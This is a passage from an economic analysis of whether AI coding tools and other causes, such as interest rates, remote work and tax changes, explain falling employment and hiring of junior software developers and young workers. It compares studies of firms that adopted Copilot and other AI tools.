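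The two sides also disagree about which occupations are sensitive to interest rates. In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used estimates by Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. On average, occupations more exposed to AI respond less to interest rates. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs fell behind whether their occupation's sensitivity to rates was high or low.

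Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study's finding that monetary policy particularly affects workers whose tasks are easy to automate. The study's estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish workers by age, so they may miss what an unusually steep rise in rates did to young developers. The almost unchanged estimate in the table above, 17.8 instead of 17.9 points, is therefore weaker evidence against the interest-rate explanation than it looks.

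Frank and colleagues reached a different result with their unemployment records. When they allowed the effect of AI exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the rate accounted for most of the change, and adding a separate effect after ChatGPT's release barely improved the fit. But rates rose steeply only once in their sample, so their effect would be hard to distinguish from that of anything else that changed in 2022 and persisted, including remote work.

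*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives the most useful estimate of how much interest rates contributed. It uses government records that match employers to their workers, grouped by state and industry. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

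Tucker finds that hiring in the exposed industries dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that interest rates can't explain the speed of this drop. But the drop also seems too fast for AI to have caused it, for the reasons Iscenko and Curto Millet give. Some of Tucker's comparisons also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because these industries employed fewer young workers. The rate is hires divided by employment, so it rises when employment shrinks, even if the number of hires stays the same.

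Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the fall before 2024, and they attribute the drop in young developers' employment to various factors. When they compared young workers within the same firms, the relative decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Those estimates have since become less reliable, so they don't establish that an AI effect began that year.

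### Remote work

Beginners need more supervision than experienced workers and learn partly from the people around them. If remote work makes supervision and learning harder, employers have reason to hire people who already know the job. This explanation has the advantage of directly predicting an age gap.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, set out the logic in a model where hiring a junior is partly an investment in a future senior. In simplified form:

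value of a junior = (yearly profit from the junior + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (discount rate + promotion rate + quit rate)

Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm and a junior brings in $5,000 a year after pay and supervision costs. Each year a quarter of juniors become seniors and 15% leave, and the firm discounts future profits by 5%. A junior is then worth about $67,000. If remote work halves the promotion rate and extra supervision cuts the yearly profit to $2,000, that value drops to about $45,000. If recruiting costs are equal and the value of a senior doesn't change, the junior share of hires would fall from 40% to 31%.

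To test the idea, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the junior share of hires was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to remote work by how many of its job postings in 2021–22 offered work from home at least one day a week.

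The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same jobs. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Lambert and Schindler first estimated each effect separately, and found that the junior share of hires fell 1.34 points more for each standard deviation of AI exposure and 1.69 points more for each standard deviation of remote-work exposure. When they included both at once, the remote-work estimate fell only to 1.42 points, but the AI estimate fell to 0.41. The result holds when they leave out computing occupations, and in most tests with other measures of AI exposure.

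They also looked at what firms had actually done. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later shifted toward experienced workers by about one percentage point more than otherwise similar firms that didn't. They could not run the same test for AI because there are no comparable data on firms' use of AI at this scale. Firms that adopted remote work may also differ from others in ways that matching on occupations doesn't capture.

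Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different conclusion using payroll data. Holding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work constant reduces the shortfall only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young people in exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where neither remote supervision nor outsourcing is a likely cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson's team identifies juniors by age in payroll records, while Lambert and Schindler identify them by job level in online profiles.

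Neither comparison can separate the effects of AI and remote work on software developers, who rank near the top in exposure to both. Researchers have to rely on occupations that rank high on one and low on the other, such as tellers and lawyers, and assume that developers respond in the same way.

Evidence from inside a single company avoids some of this problem. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed post (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), describes a Fortune 500 company whose employees received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, with the biggest difference among younger workers. When the company closed its offices in the pandemic, it hired fewer inexperienced people. After reopening, it resumed hiring them for teams that worked together in person but kept favoring experienced people for teams spread across locations. Interest rates and AI tools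 presumably affected both kinds of team, so distance is the most natural explanation for the difference in hiring. This is the best evidence for the remote-work explanation, although data from one company can't establish the size of the national effect.

To get a national estimate, Emanuel and her colleagues compared graduates in jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with graduates in jobs that they can't, such as mechanical engineering. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since before the pandemic. That rise was small, from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. These rates cover graduates of all kinds, so the 64% is not the share of lost junior developer jobs that remote work explains.

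Remote work fits the timing only if its effect was delayed. The shift to remote work happened in 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the clear break in junior hiring to late 2022. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates the start of the decline in the same chart to early 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers adjusted once emergency arrangements had become permanent. A lasting cut in junior hiring could then reduce headcount for several years, as smaller classes of beginners replaced larger ones. Headcount should level off once all the 22-to-25-year-olds come from the smaller classes, so a gap that keeps widening well beyond 2026 would count against this explanation.

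Remote work may also have made junior jobs easier for AI to do. Deming argues that remote work split these jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. If so, the two explanations overlap, and a regression that attributes a separate share of the fall to each could mislead.

### Weak hiring overall

Hiring has been slow across the whole US economy. EPI calculates that monthly hires averaged 3.3% of employment in the year to March 2026, down from 4.4% in spring 2022. That is about the same as in 2013–14, when the country was still recovering from the Great Recession. Few people are being laid off, but few are quitting, so there are fewer vacancies for newcomers to fill. Economists at the St. Louis Fed call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market.

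Employers may also become choosier in a downturn. In a model by Forsythe (2022), firms hire all applicants when labor is scarce but switch to experienced ones when a downturn brings more applicants per vacancy. In the model, young workers' pay also responds more to downturns than older workers' pay does, but the payroll records show no such difference in base pay.

*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (Rodgers and Kassens, St. Louis Fed, 2026) estimates how much weak hiring has hurt young people's employment. The share of 18-to-24-year-olds with a job fell 2.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. The paper attributes most of this decline to the fall in job openings and roughly 45% to growing demand for AI skills. These contributions can add up to more than 100% because other factors raised the share.

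The AI measure in this analysis counts postings that ask for skills such as machine learning. It captures employers raising their requirements, but would miss a company that stopped hiring juniors because AI does their work. Such a company would post fewer jobs, so the method would count the effect of AI as part of the fall in openings. Some of the results are also hard to believe, such as the estimate that the shrinking of manufacturing reduced unemployment among recent graduates by 1.6 points. The analysis shows that weak hiring and young people's difficulties go together, but it can't show what made hiring weak.

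EPI argues more simply against AI as the cause, noting that between 2023 and 2026 hiring fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole. But these figures cover workers of all ages, so they can't show whether a bank or software company has replaced junior hires with senior ones. A general slowdown also doesn't explain why employment of young people in jobs less exposed to AI grew by about 10% in the payroll data over the same period.

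Past recessions show that a fall of this size can happen without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same kind of government records as Tucker. It measures how employment of 22-to-24-year-olds changed in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracts the same measure for 35-to-44-year-olds.

| Period | Relative change for young workers in exposed industries |
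|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −15.5% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −17.6% |
| 2021–22 to the end of 2025 | −16.3% |

In both earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment seems to have risen by about 2%, though the estimate is imprecise. The earlier periods also included recessions, and there has been none since 2022. The comparison shows that something other than AI can hit this group this hard, but it doesn't explain why the youngest workers have done so badly this time while their older colleagues have not.

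### Is it really about college degrees?

Education is the only characteristic that seriously weakens the Stanford result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall drops from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant.

The 8.0-point estimate is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3 points, so it includes both zero and the original 17.9-point shortfall. Exposure and education are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, which leaves few suitable comparisons.

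The weight the smaller estimate deserves depends on why education matters. Education could be a *confounder*, a separate cause that happens to go along with AI exposure. For example, the pandemic disrupted schooling, and employers may have found recent graduates less prepared. That would have reduced hiring in jobs that require degrees even without ChatGPT, and the smaller estimate would be the better one.

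Alternatively, education could be part of how AI affects hiring. Language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If employers need fewer beginners because AI now supplies that knowledge, the effect will be largest in the occupations with the most graduates. Holding the college share constant would then remove part of the effect being measured, so the larger estimate would be better.

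Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair. They also split occupations by education, with mixed results. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people in the jobs most exposed to AI clearly fell behind, and workers up to age 30 did too. A shock to college graduates can't easily explain this. Employment of young people fell overall in occupations where more than 70% have degrees, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs.

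That second pattern matters for software, where most workers have degrees. It is consistent with a general weakening of the market for new graduates, which is how Frank and colleagues interpret it. They also matched graduates to 3 million course syllabi and found that, after ChatGPT's release, those whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills found jobs faster. This is some evidence against the channel explanation, though the effects are small, the most recent syllabi date from 2017, and students choose their own courses.

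### The tax change and the surge in graduates

Starting with the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Before then, they could deduct the full cost immediately. A startup that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers had no profit, but under the new rule it owed tax as if it had made a profit of at least $800,000 that year. Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025.

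The rule took effect at the right time and applied directly to software. Frank and colleagues list it as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results hold when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so the rule can't explain the wider gap, though it may still have affected developers. The rule also applied to senior salaries as much as junior ones, and it can't explain why the junior share of hires fell in Britain, Canada and Australia.

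The surge in computer science graduates probably contributes to their high unemployment, but it can't explain why fewer young developers have jobs. More applicants should also have held down young developers' pay, but at first it grew faster than older developers' pay.

### How well each explanation fits

Several of these causes probably worked together. The case for interest rates and the end of the boom is strongest for 2022 and 2023, when demand fell too early and too fast for AI to be the main reason. That case weakens with each year the gap keeps widening. Remote work and a generally weaker market for graduates remain serious alternatives to AI as explanations for the later period.

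In the payroll data, young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude's users mainly hand over whole tasks, and showed no similar pattern where they mainly use it for help. AI fits this pattern better than interest rates, remote work or education, which give no obvious reason to expect it.

| Explanation | Facts it can account for | Facts it has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pandemic boom | Demand fell from early 2022, especially in technology | Exposed jobs fell well below their pre-pandemic position; the gap exists outside technology |
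| Higher interest rates | Job postings peaked as rates began to rise; a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group first | The gap kept widening after rates came down |
| Remote work | Employers shifted toward experienced workers in four countries | Young people also fell behind in exposed jobs that can't move home |
| Weak hiring overall | Young people struggle to get in while layoffs stay low | Employment of young people in less exposed jobs grew |
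| Weaker market for graduates | Holding college share constant halves the gap | The gap also appears in jobs that few graduates do |
| Section 174 | Developer hiring weakened in 2022 | Older developers fared better; junior hiring also fell abroad |
| More computer science graduates | Unemployment among them is high | Fewer young developers have jobs |
| AI tools | The gap keeps widening, mainly affects the young and is largest where AI use is mostly automation | The decline began before ChatGPT and was rapid before most companies had adopted AI |

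## What happens to hiring after a company adopts an AI coding tool?

Large companies that bought GitHub Copilot probably hired fewer junior developers as a result, but there is no sign that they laid off more people. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) estimates that adoption cut hiring of all technical workers by 29% and hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%. Both estimates are very uncertain. Studies that used other signs of adoption found that junior employment at adopting companies fell by 9%, rose by 12% or did not change.

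### Why comparing adopters with other companies misleads

Companies that adopted an AI tool were already different from those that didn't, so comparing the two groups doesn't fully isolate the tool's effect. The comparison does help separate that effect from those of higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom, which affected both groups.

Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 companies based in the Americas and Europe that already used GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code. These companies employ about 38% of the US programming workforce. By June 2025, 62% of them had bought Copilot. In September 2022, before the version for large companies went on sale, the companies that later bought it averaged 10,754 employees, compared with 4,218 at the others. Their headcount had also grown about twice as fast over the previous year.

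The researchers first made two ordinary comparisons, to see what such data would seem to show.

| Comparison | Technical hires | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each company's own adoption date | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Eventual adopters against non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10.1% | +6.7% |

AI adoption appears to reduce jobs when measured by hires but to add them when measured by headcount. The results differ because the companies that later adopted AI tools had hired exceptionally fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022. Their later hiring looks weak compared with that boom, but most of the people they hired during it stayed, so their headcount remained above its level before the boom.

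A tool that has no effect can produce the same contradiction. Suppose two companies each start with 1,000 developers and lose 100 a year. Company A hires 300 in the first year and 200 in the second, while company B hires 150 in both. Only A buys the tool, at the end of the first year. A's hiring falls by a third while B's stays the same, so the tool seems to cut jobs. But A's headcount grows 8% in the second year, from 1,200 to 1,300, while B's grows 5%, from 1,050 to 1,100, so the tool also seems to create jobs.

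### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used purchasing schedules, which led some companies to buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to hiring.

Developers at a large company usually can't install new software on their own. Legal, security and purchasing staff first have to approve the supplier and agree on a price, and getting them together takes effort. At companies that use GitHub, these people already meet for a contract review, typically once a year. Even before the business version of Copilot existed, companies made many of their changes at these reviews. The share that bought extra licenses for GitHub's ordinary platform rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

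GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. The researchers took each company's next review date from GitHub's December 2022 records, so nobody could have chosen the date with the product's effects in mind. A company due for review in March 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot months before a similar company due in October. Until October, what happened at the second company is a rough guide to what would have happened at the first without a review.

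The employment data come from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles job histories from online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. The data cover January 2021 to June 2025 and show hires, departures and headcount by role and job level.

The method works only if companies with early and late reviews would otherwise have had similar hiring trends. Before the launch, the two groups had similar hiring rates, separation rates, industries and shares of junior staff. They differed in size because GitHub's salespeople, who earn more from bigger contracts, had signed up the largest customers early in the calendar year. When the researchers allowed hiring trends to differ by company size and industry, their main estimate changed by less than one percentage point.

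Companies also don't seem to have rushed to buy Copilot ahead of their reviews or held off until then. In each month before a review, about 4% of the companies that hadn't yet adopted it did so, and the rate then jumped in the month of the review.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

A year after its review, a company was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting for a review. It also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month (95% confidence interval from less than 1% to 14%).

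The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed companies, but the review didn't change whether most of them adopted Copilot. Some would have bought it within a year anyway, and others still hadn't bought it by then. If a review affects hiring only by leading companies to adopt Copilot, the whole effect must come from the companies that adopted it because of the review.

Suppose 100 companies normally hire 100 people each per quarter. Reviews lead 20 of them to adopt Copilot, and total hiring falls from 10,000 to 9,400. If the other 80 companies haven't changed their hiring, the 20 adopters account for the whole drop of 600, so each hired 30 fewer people, a 30% fall. Dividing the 6% fall in total hiring by the 20% of companies that adopted because of the reviews also gives 30%.

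Raymond and Dillon make this calculation with quarterly data, in which a review raises adoption by 21.5 percentage points after a year:

effect of adoption on hiring = effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on adoption = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34

The hiring effects are in natural logarithms, so −0.34 means a 29% fall (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). A company that started at about 55 technical hires a quarter and adopted the tool because of its review would hire about 39. The fall is slightly larger in the monthly data, at 34%.

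This estimate is very uncertain, and on its own it would be suggestive at best. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so it includes zero. Some of that uncertainty comes from dividing by a small number, which magnifies any error. But even before the division, the effect of a review on total technical hiring isn't statistically significant in the quarterly data, and in the monthly data it becomes significant only in the eleventh and twelfth months.

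Separations did not clearly change. They were 2.9% higher a year after a review, well within the margin of error, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found, in payroll records, that companies adjusted through hiring instead of layoffs.

The researchers also didn't detect a change in technical headcount, but this is consistent with a fall in hiring. The average company in the sample has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. The estimated fall in headcount is 1.6%, which is close to that figure but too small to distinguish from zero.

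Companies also seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. They had about 14% fewer open technical job postings a year after a review, although the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The time postings stayed open did not clearly change.

### The missing hires were mostly junior coders

The stronger evidence comes from the kinds of jobs companies stopped filling. The researchers had an AI model read descriptions of technical jobs that began before the launch and estimate how much of each job was work Copilot could help with, such as writing, testing and debugging code.

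| More code-intensive roles | Coding share | Less code-intensive roles | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 47% | Infrastructure engineer | 19% |
| Application developer | 36% | Cybersecurity engineer | 15% |
| Data engineer | 33% | Systems engineer | 7% |
| Quality assurance engineer | 22% | Design engineer | 5% |

The fall in hiring appears in jobs that are both junior and code-intensive, and neither trait alone helps predict it. A year after a review, junior hiring in the four more code-intensive roles was about 16% lower relative to junior hiring in the other four. There was no such difference in experienced hiring.

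This result is statistically much clearer than the one for total hiring, and it is harder to attribute to other causes. A hiring freeze across a company or its technology department, or a general preference for experienced people, would have affected junior systems engineers as well as junior software engineers.

For junior software engineers alone, the estimated effect of adoption is a fall in hiring of about 40%. The interval runs from a 72% fall to a 1% rise, so it just includes zero. For experienced software engineers, the estimate is a 15% fall, with an interval from a 56% fall to a 64% rise. The researchers describe hiring of experienced engineers as stable, but it would be safer to say they can't tell how it changed.

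Some juniors may have started in less code-intensive technical jobs instead. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires at these companies went into the more code-intensive roles. The estimates imply that adoption reduces this share to 52%, and that a larger share start in areas such as infrastructure and security. For graduates who are flexible about the type of technical job, the loss may therefore be smaller than the 40% figure.

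Companies also became choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new hires at this level had about 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Hiring from outside the company was about 13% lower, while the number of positions filled by existing staff did not clearly change. Many of the online profiles lack degree information, so the figures on qualifications are somewhat uncertain. If they are right, developers with only a few years' experience may also have found it harder to move between these companies.

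### Could the reviews have affected hiring in some other way?

The calculation fails if contract reviews coincide with something else that reduces hiring, such as annual budget cuts. Raymond and Dillon tested for this in two ways.

They first looked at accountants, who work at nearly all of these companies and don't use Copilot to write software. If reviews had coincided with company-wide hiring freezes, or with purchases of general office AI, accountant hiring should have fallen too. It was about 4% higher a year after a review, which is indistinguishable from no change.

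They then repeated the analysis with every review date moved back a year, before companies could buy the business version. Technical hiring did not change significantly after these earlier dates. This check is weaker than it looks, because its data stop after two quarters, while most of the real fall came in the third and fourth. At two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower after the earlier dates and about 5% lower after the real reviews, and neither figure differs clearly from zero. The check would detect an abrupt budget cut at the review, but could miss one that reduced hiring as gradually as Copilot seems to have.

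The researchers also considered whether companies had moved the work abroad. In 2021 and 2022, about 58% of the companies employed technical workers in India, and AI tools might have made it easier to give those workers more of the work. After a review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the companies' home countries. This shows no sign of a shift to India, but the Indian estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

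### How much of the hiring slump was due to Copilot?

Technical hiring at these companies began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot went on sale. The average monthly hiring rate also fell at companies that never bought it, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

Across the companies with a review in 2023, technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. This matches the estimated effect of adoption only by coincidence. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions. It is 10% if the effect of a review applies to all companies, 19% if the effect of adoption applies only to companies that a review swayed, and 51% if every adopter cut its hiring as much as those companies did.

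On these figures, about half or more of the slump came from something other than Copilot, which fits the evidence that interest rates and the end of the boom hit technology hiring first. But Copilot's share could be higher than 51%, because companies that bought it eagerly, without waiting for a review, might have cut hiring by more than the others, or by less. The shares are also at least as uncertain as the estimate they are based on. They cover technical workers of every level, so Copilot's share of the fall in hiring of junior coders could be larger. The rest of the slump would include any effect of other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, as well as economic conditions.

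### Which companies and tools the estimates cover

The average company in the study is 47 years old and employs more than 8,000 people. A startup can buy a coding tool in an afternoon and reorganize around it within weeks. Startups may also be quicker to launch more products when software becomes cheaper to develop, which could lead them to hire more developers.

The estimates describe the first year after a review, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions in a chat window. The data end in June 2025, before coding agents spread widely in large companies. Agents could replace more of the work junior developers do, or begin to affect experienced developers. The results might overstate the long-run effect of the older tools if managers stopped hiring because they expected more from Copilot than it delivered.

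A 40% fall at the companies that adopted because of a review does not mean junior developer jobs fell 40% nationwide. Some people these companies didn't hire will have found work at smaller firms. But if adopters took customers from rivals, those rivals may also have hired less, which the study would miss.

Eleanor Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Lindsey Raymond is at MIT and has received a Microsoft Research fellowship. Their ties to Microsoft gave them access to purchase records that outsiders rarely see. A finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does little to promote the product, though it might appeal to customers who want to save on staff, so it would be good for independent researchers to repeat the analysis.

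### Why other studies reach different answers

Two other studies of adopting companies use the same Revelio profiles and both define junior workers as those in the two lowest job levels, but they reach opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from which companies they count as adopters and which companies they compare them with.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, counted a US company as an adopter if it had advertised a job that involved building generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 companies (3.7%) had done so. In the six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell about 9% relative to non-adopters, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mostly from reduced junior hiring, and that hiring may have dropped by much more than 9%.

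However, the decline began in the first quarter of 2023, before most of these companies had posted their first such advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work. But their adopters were also far more likely than other companies to be in the information sector, where a boom was ending.

They reply that the 9% fall remains when they compare juniors with seniors at the same company and allow for a separate junior trend in each industry. When they line companies up by the date of their first advertisement, junior employment falls 8% over the next two years, with no gap beforehand. They also find no sign that juniors at adopting companies respond more strongly to changes in monetary policy.

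These tests deal with selection much better than the simple comparisons in the Copilot data, but they can't rule out that a company hiring people to integrate AI is also reorganizing in other ways that reduce its need for beginners. Job advertisements are also an imperfect sign of adoption, because they miss companies whose staff use AI but that never advertised for people to integrate it. Still, after ChatGPT's release, workers at the adopting companies began mentioning generative AI in their profiles much more often than workers elsewhere, which suggests that the measure at least partly reflects actual adoption.

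Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured AI adoption using payment records for 21,559 US firms from Ramp, a company that processes business card payments and bills. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI suppliers for three months in a row. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee grew their total headcount by 10.2% over the following two years, relative to similar firms that adopted later. Their entry-level headcount grew 12%, and their entry-level engineering jobs grew about 6%. The other two thirds showed no significant change.

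The heavy spenders are much smaller than Copilot's corporate customers. They averaged 27 employees and spent about $34 per employee a month, or roughly $900 in total. For a firm that size, 10% growth means hiring fewer than three extra people. It is hard to believe that spending $900 a month on AI caused much of the later growth, which reached about 57% two years after adoption. A startup that has just raised money might subscribe to AI tools and start hiring at about the same time, and the funding would have caused both.

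Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of this bias, but it can't account for a burst of growth that begins at the same time as the AI subscription. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms. Kharazian, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, responds that growth speeds up after adoption even among firms that had been growing at similar rates. That is true on average, but it doesn't show which caused which. The study is good evidence that heavy AI use and junior hiring can occur together at small, fast-growing firms, but weak evidence that AI causes the hiring.

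In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged the use of AI chatbots did not differ from others in their hiring of early-career workers, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). Young people's employment in exposed occupations also declined no more steeply at those workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours.

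This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI caused the decline, because the Danish researchers asked workers directly about AI use and had reliable official employment records. But encouraging workers to use a chatbot is a milder change than buying a coding tool for most of the technical staff. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had still used them on the job. Even where employers combined encouragement with training and their own chatbot, only 28% used one daily. If AI affects hiring in proportion to how much people use it, comparing workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbots would capture only part of the effect.

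The Copilot result is also consistent with the 2% limit, because that study found only a 1.6% fall in technical headcount, despite a much larger estimated fall in hiring of junior software engineers. An effect of that kind could go undetected in an average that includes teachers, lawyers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any single occupation, but their estimates for one occupation are less precise than those for all 11 combined.

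| Study | Sign of adoption | Companies | Result for junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot license, with timing based on contract reviews | Large GitHub customers; adopters average 10,754 employees | Hiring of software engineers about 40% lower |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for someone to integrate generative AI | US companies; adopters average 546 employees | Employment about 9% lower |
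| Kharazian and colleagues | High spending on AI per employee | US Ramp customers; heavy spenders average 27 employees | Employment 12% higher |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbot use | Danish workplaces with staff in exposed occupations | No detectable change |

Only the first of these studies examines adoption that was plausibly unrelated to a company's own growth. It therefore deserves the most weight on whether AI coding tools reduce junior hiring at large companies, but it can't show what happens at a firm of 27 people.

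For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Most executives could give that answer even if the Copilot estimates are correct. At the companies that adopted because of a review, the missing technical hires amount to less than 0.2% of the total workforce per quarter. With no layoffs and little change in headcount, a senior executive might not notice the drop in hiring, or might attribute it to a tight budget. The survey is much better evidence against large job losses than against a fall in hiring for one kind of junior job.

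The same executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on another survey of executives, found that larger companies expect AI to shrink their workforces, while smaller ones expect modest gains.

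## Why would AI reduce demand for juniors more than for seniors?

Junior hiring fell, including at large companies that bought Copilot, even though early research suggested that beginners had the most to gain from AI tools, which might have led companies to want more juniors. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) cite studies in which AI assistance sped up software work, often with large gains for less experienced developers. They also cite a trial in which the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers.

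The two findings are compatible because the experiments measured how much one person can do, while hiring depends on how many people a company needs.

### How bigger gains can mean fewer jobs

The number of people a company needs in any group follows from a simple identity:

workers needed = share of work assigned to the group × total work ÷ output per worker

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of work a year. Juniors do 40% of it at 10 units each, and seniors do the rest at 20 units each, so the company needs 40 juniors and 30 seniors. AI then raises a junior's output by 50% and a senior's by 20%. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

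| | Juniors needed | Seniors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 30 |
| Output per worker rises | 27 | 25 |
| Juniors' share of the work falls from 40% to 30% | 20 | 29 |
| Total work grows by 20% | 24 | 35 |

The company ends up with 40% fewer juniors and 17% more seniors, even though the tool helped juniors more. It would need twice as much work as before to keep all 40 juniors. Whether cheaper software would create that much demand is a separate question.

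The identity doesn't explain why juniors' share of the work would fall. With pay unchanged, a unit of junior work now costs a third less and a unit of senior work only a sixth less, so the company has a reason to give juniors a larger share. Any explanation of the age gap has to include an effect that outweighs this incentive.

### Textbook knowledge and experience

One explanation is that AI replaces the kind of knowledge beginners have. *Codified knowledge* is knowledge that people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language. *Tacit knowledge* comes from practice, such as a sense of which parts of an old system will break when someone changes the billing code. Language models learn from text, so they are strong on codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

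Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this idea by scoring occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score is based on the formal education a job requires and on subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score is based on required work experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

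The finding about young workers loses statistical significance when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. This is to be expected, because they built the codified score largely from education. The finding therefore can't separate the effect of AI from other problems in the graduate job market. The finding about experienced workers is stronger because it remains significant in the same comparison.

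In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements and judge which ones AI could speed up substantially. Senior jobs had higher exposure on average than junior ones. If that is right, it is too simple to say that AI can do junior work but not senior work. The age gap must depend on what happens after AI speeds up a task, particularly whether the company still needs the person who used to do it.

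### Work that seniors no longer delegate

A manager deciding whether to hire a junior compares a junior who has AI with a senior who has AI, not with a junior who doesn't.

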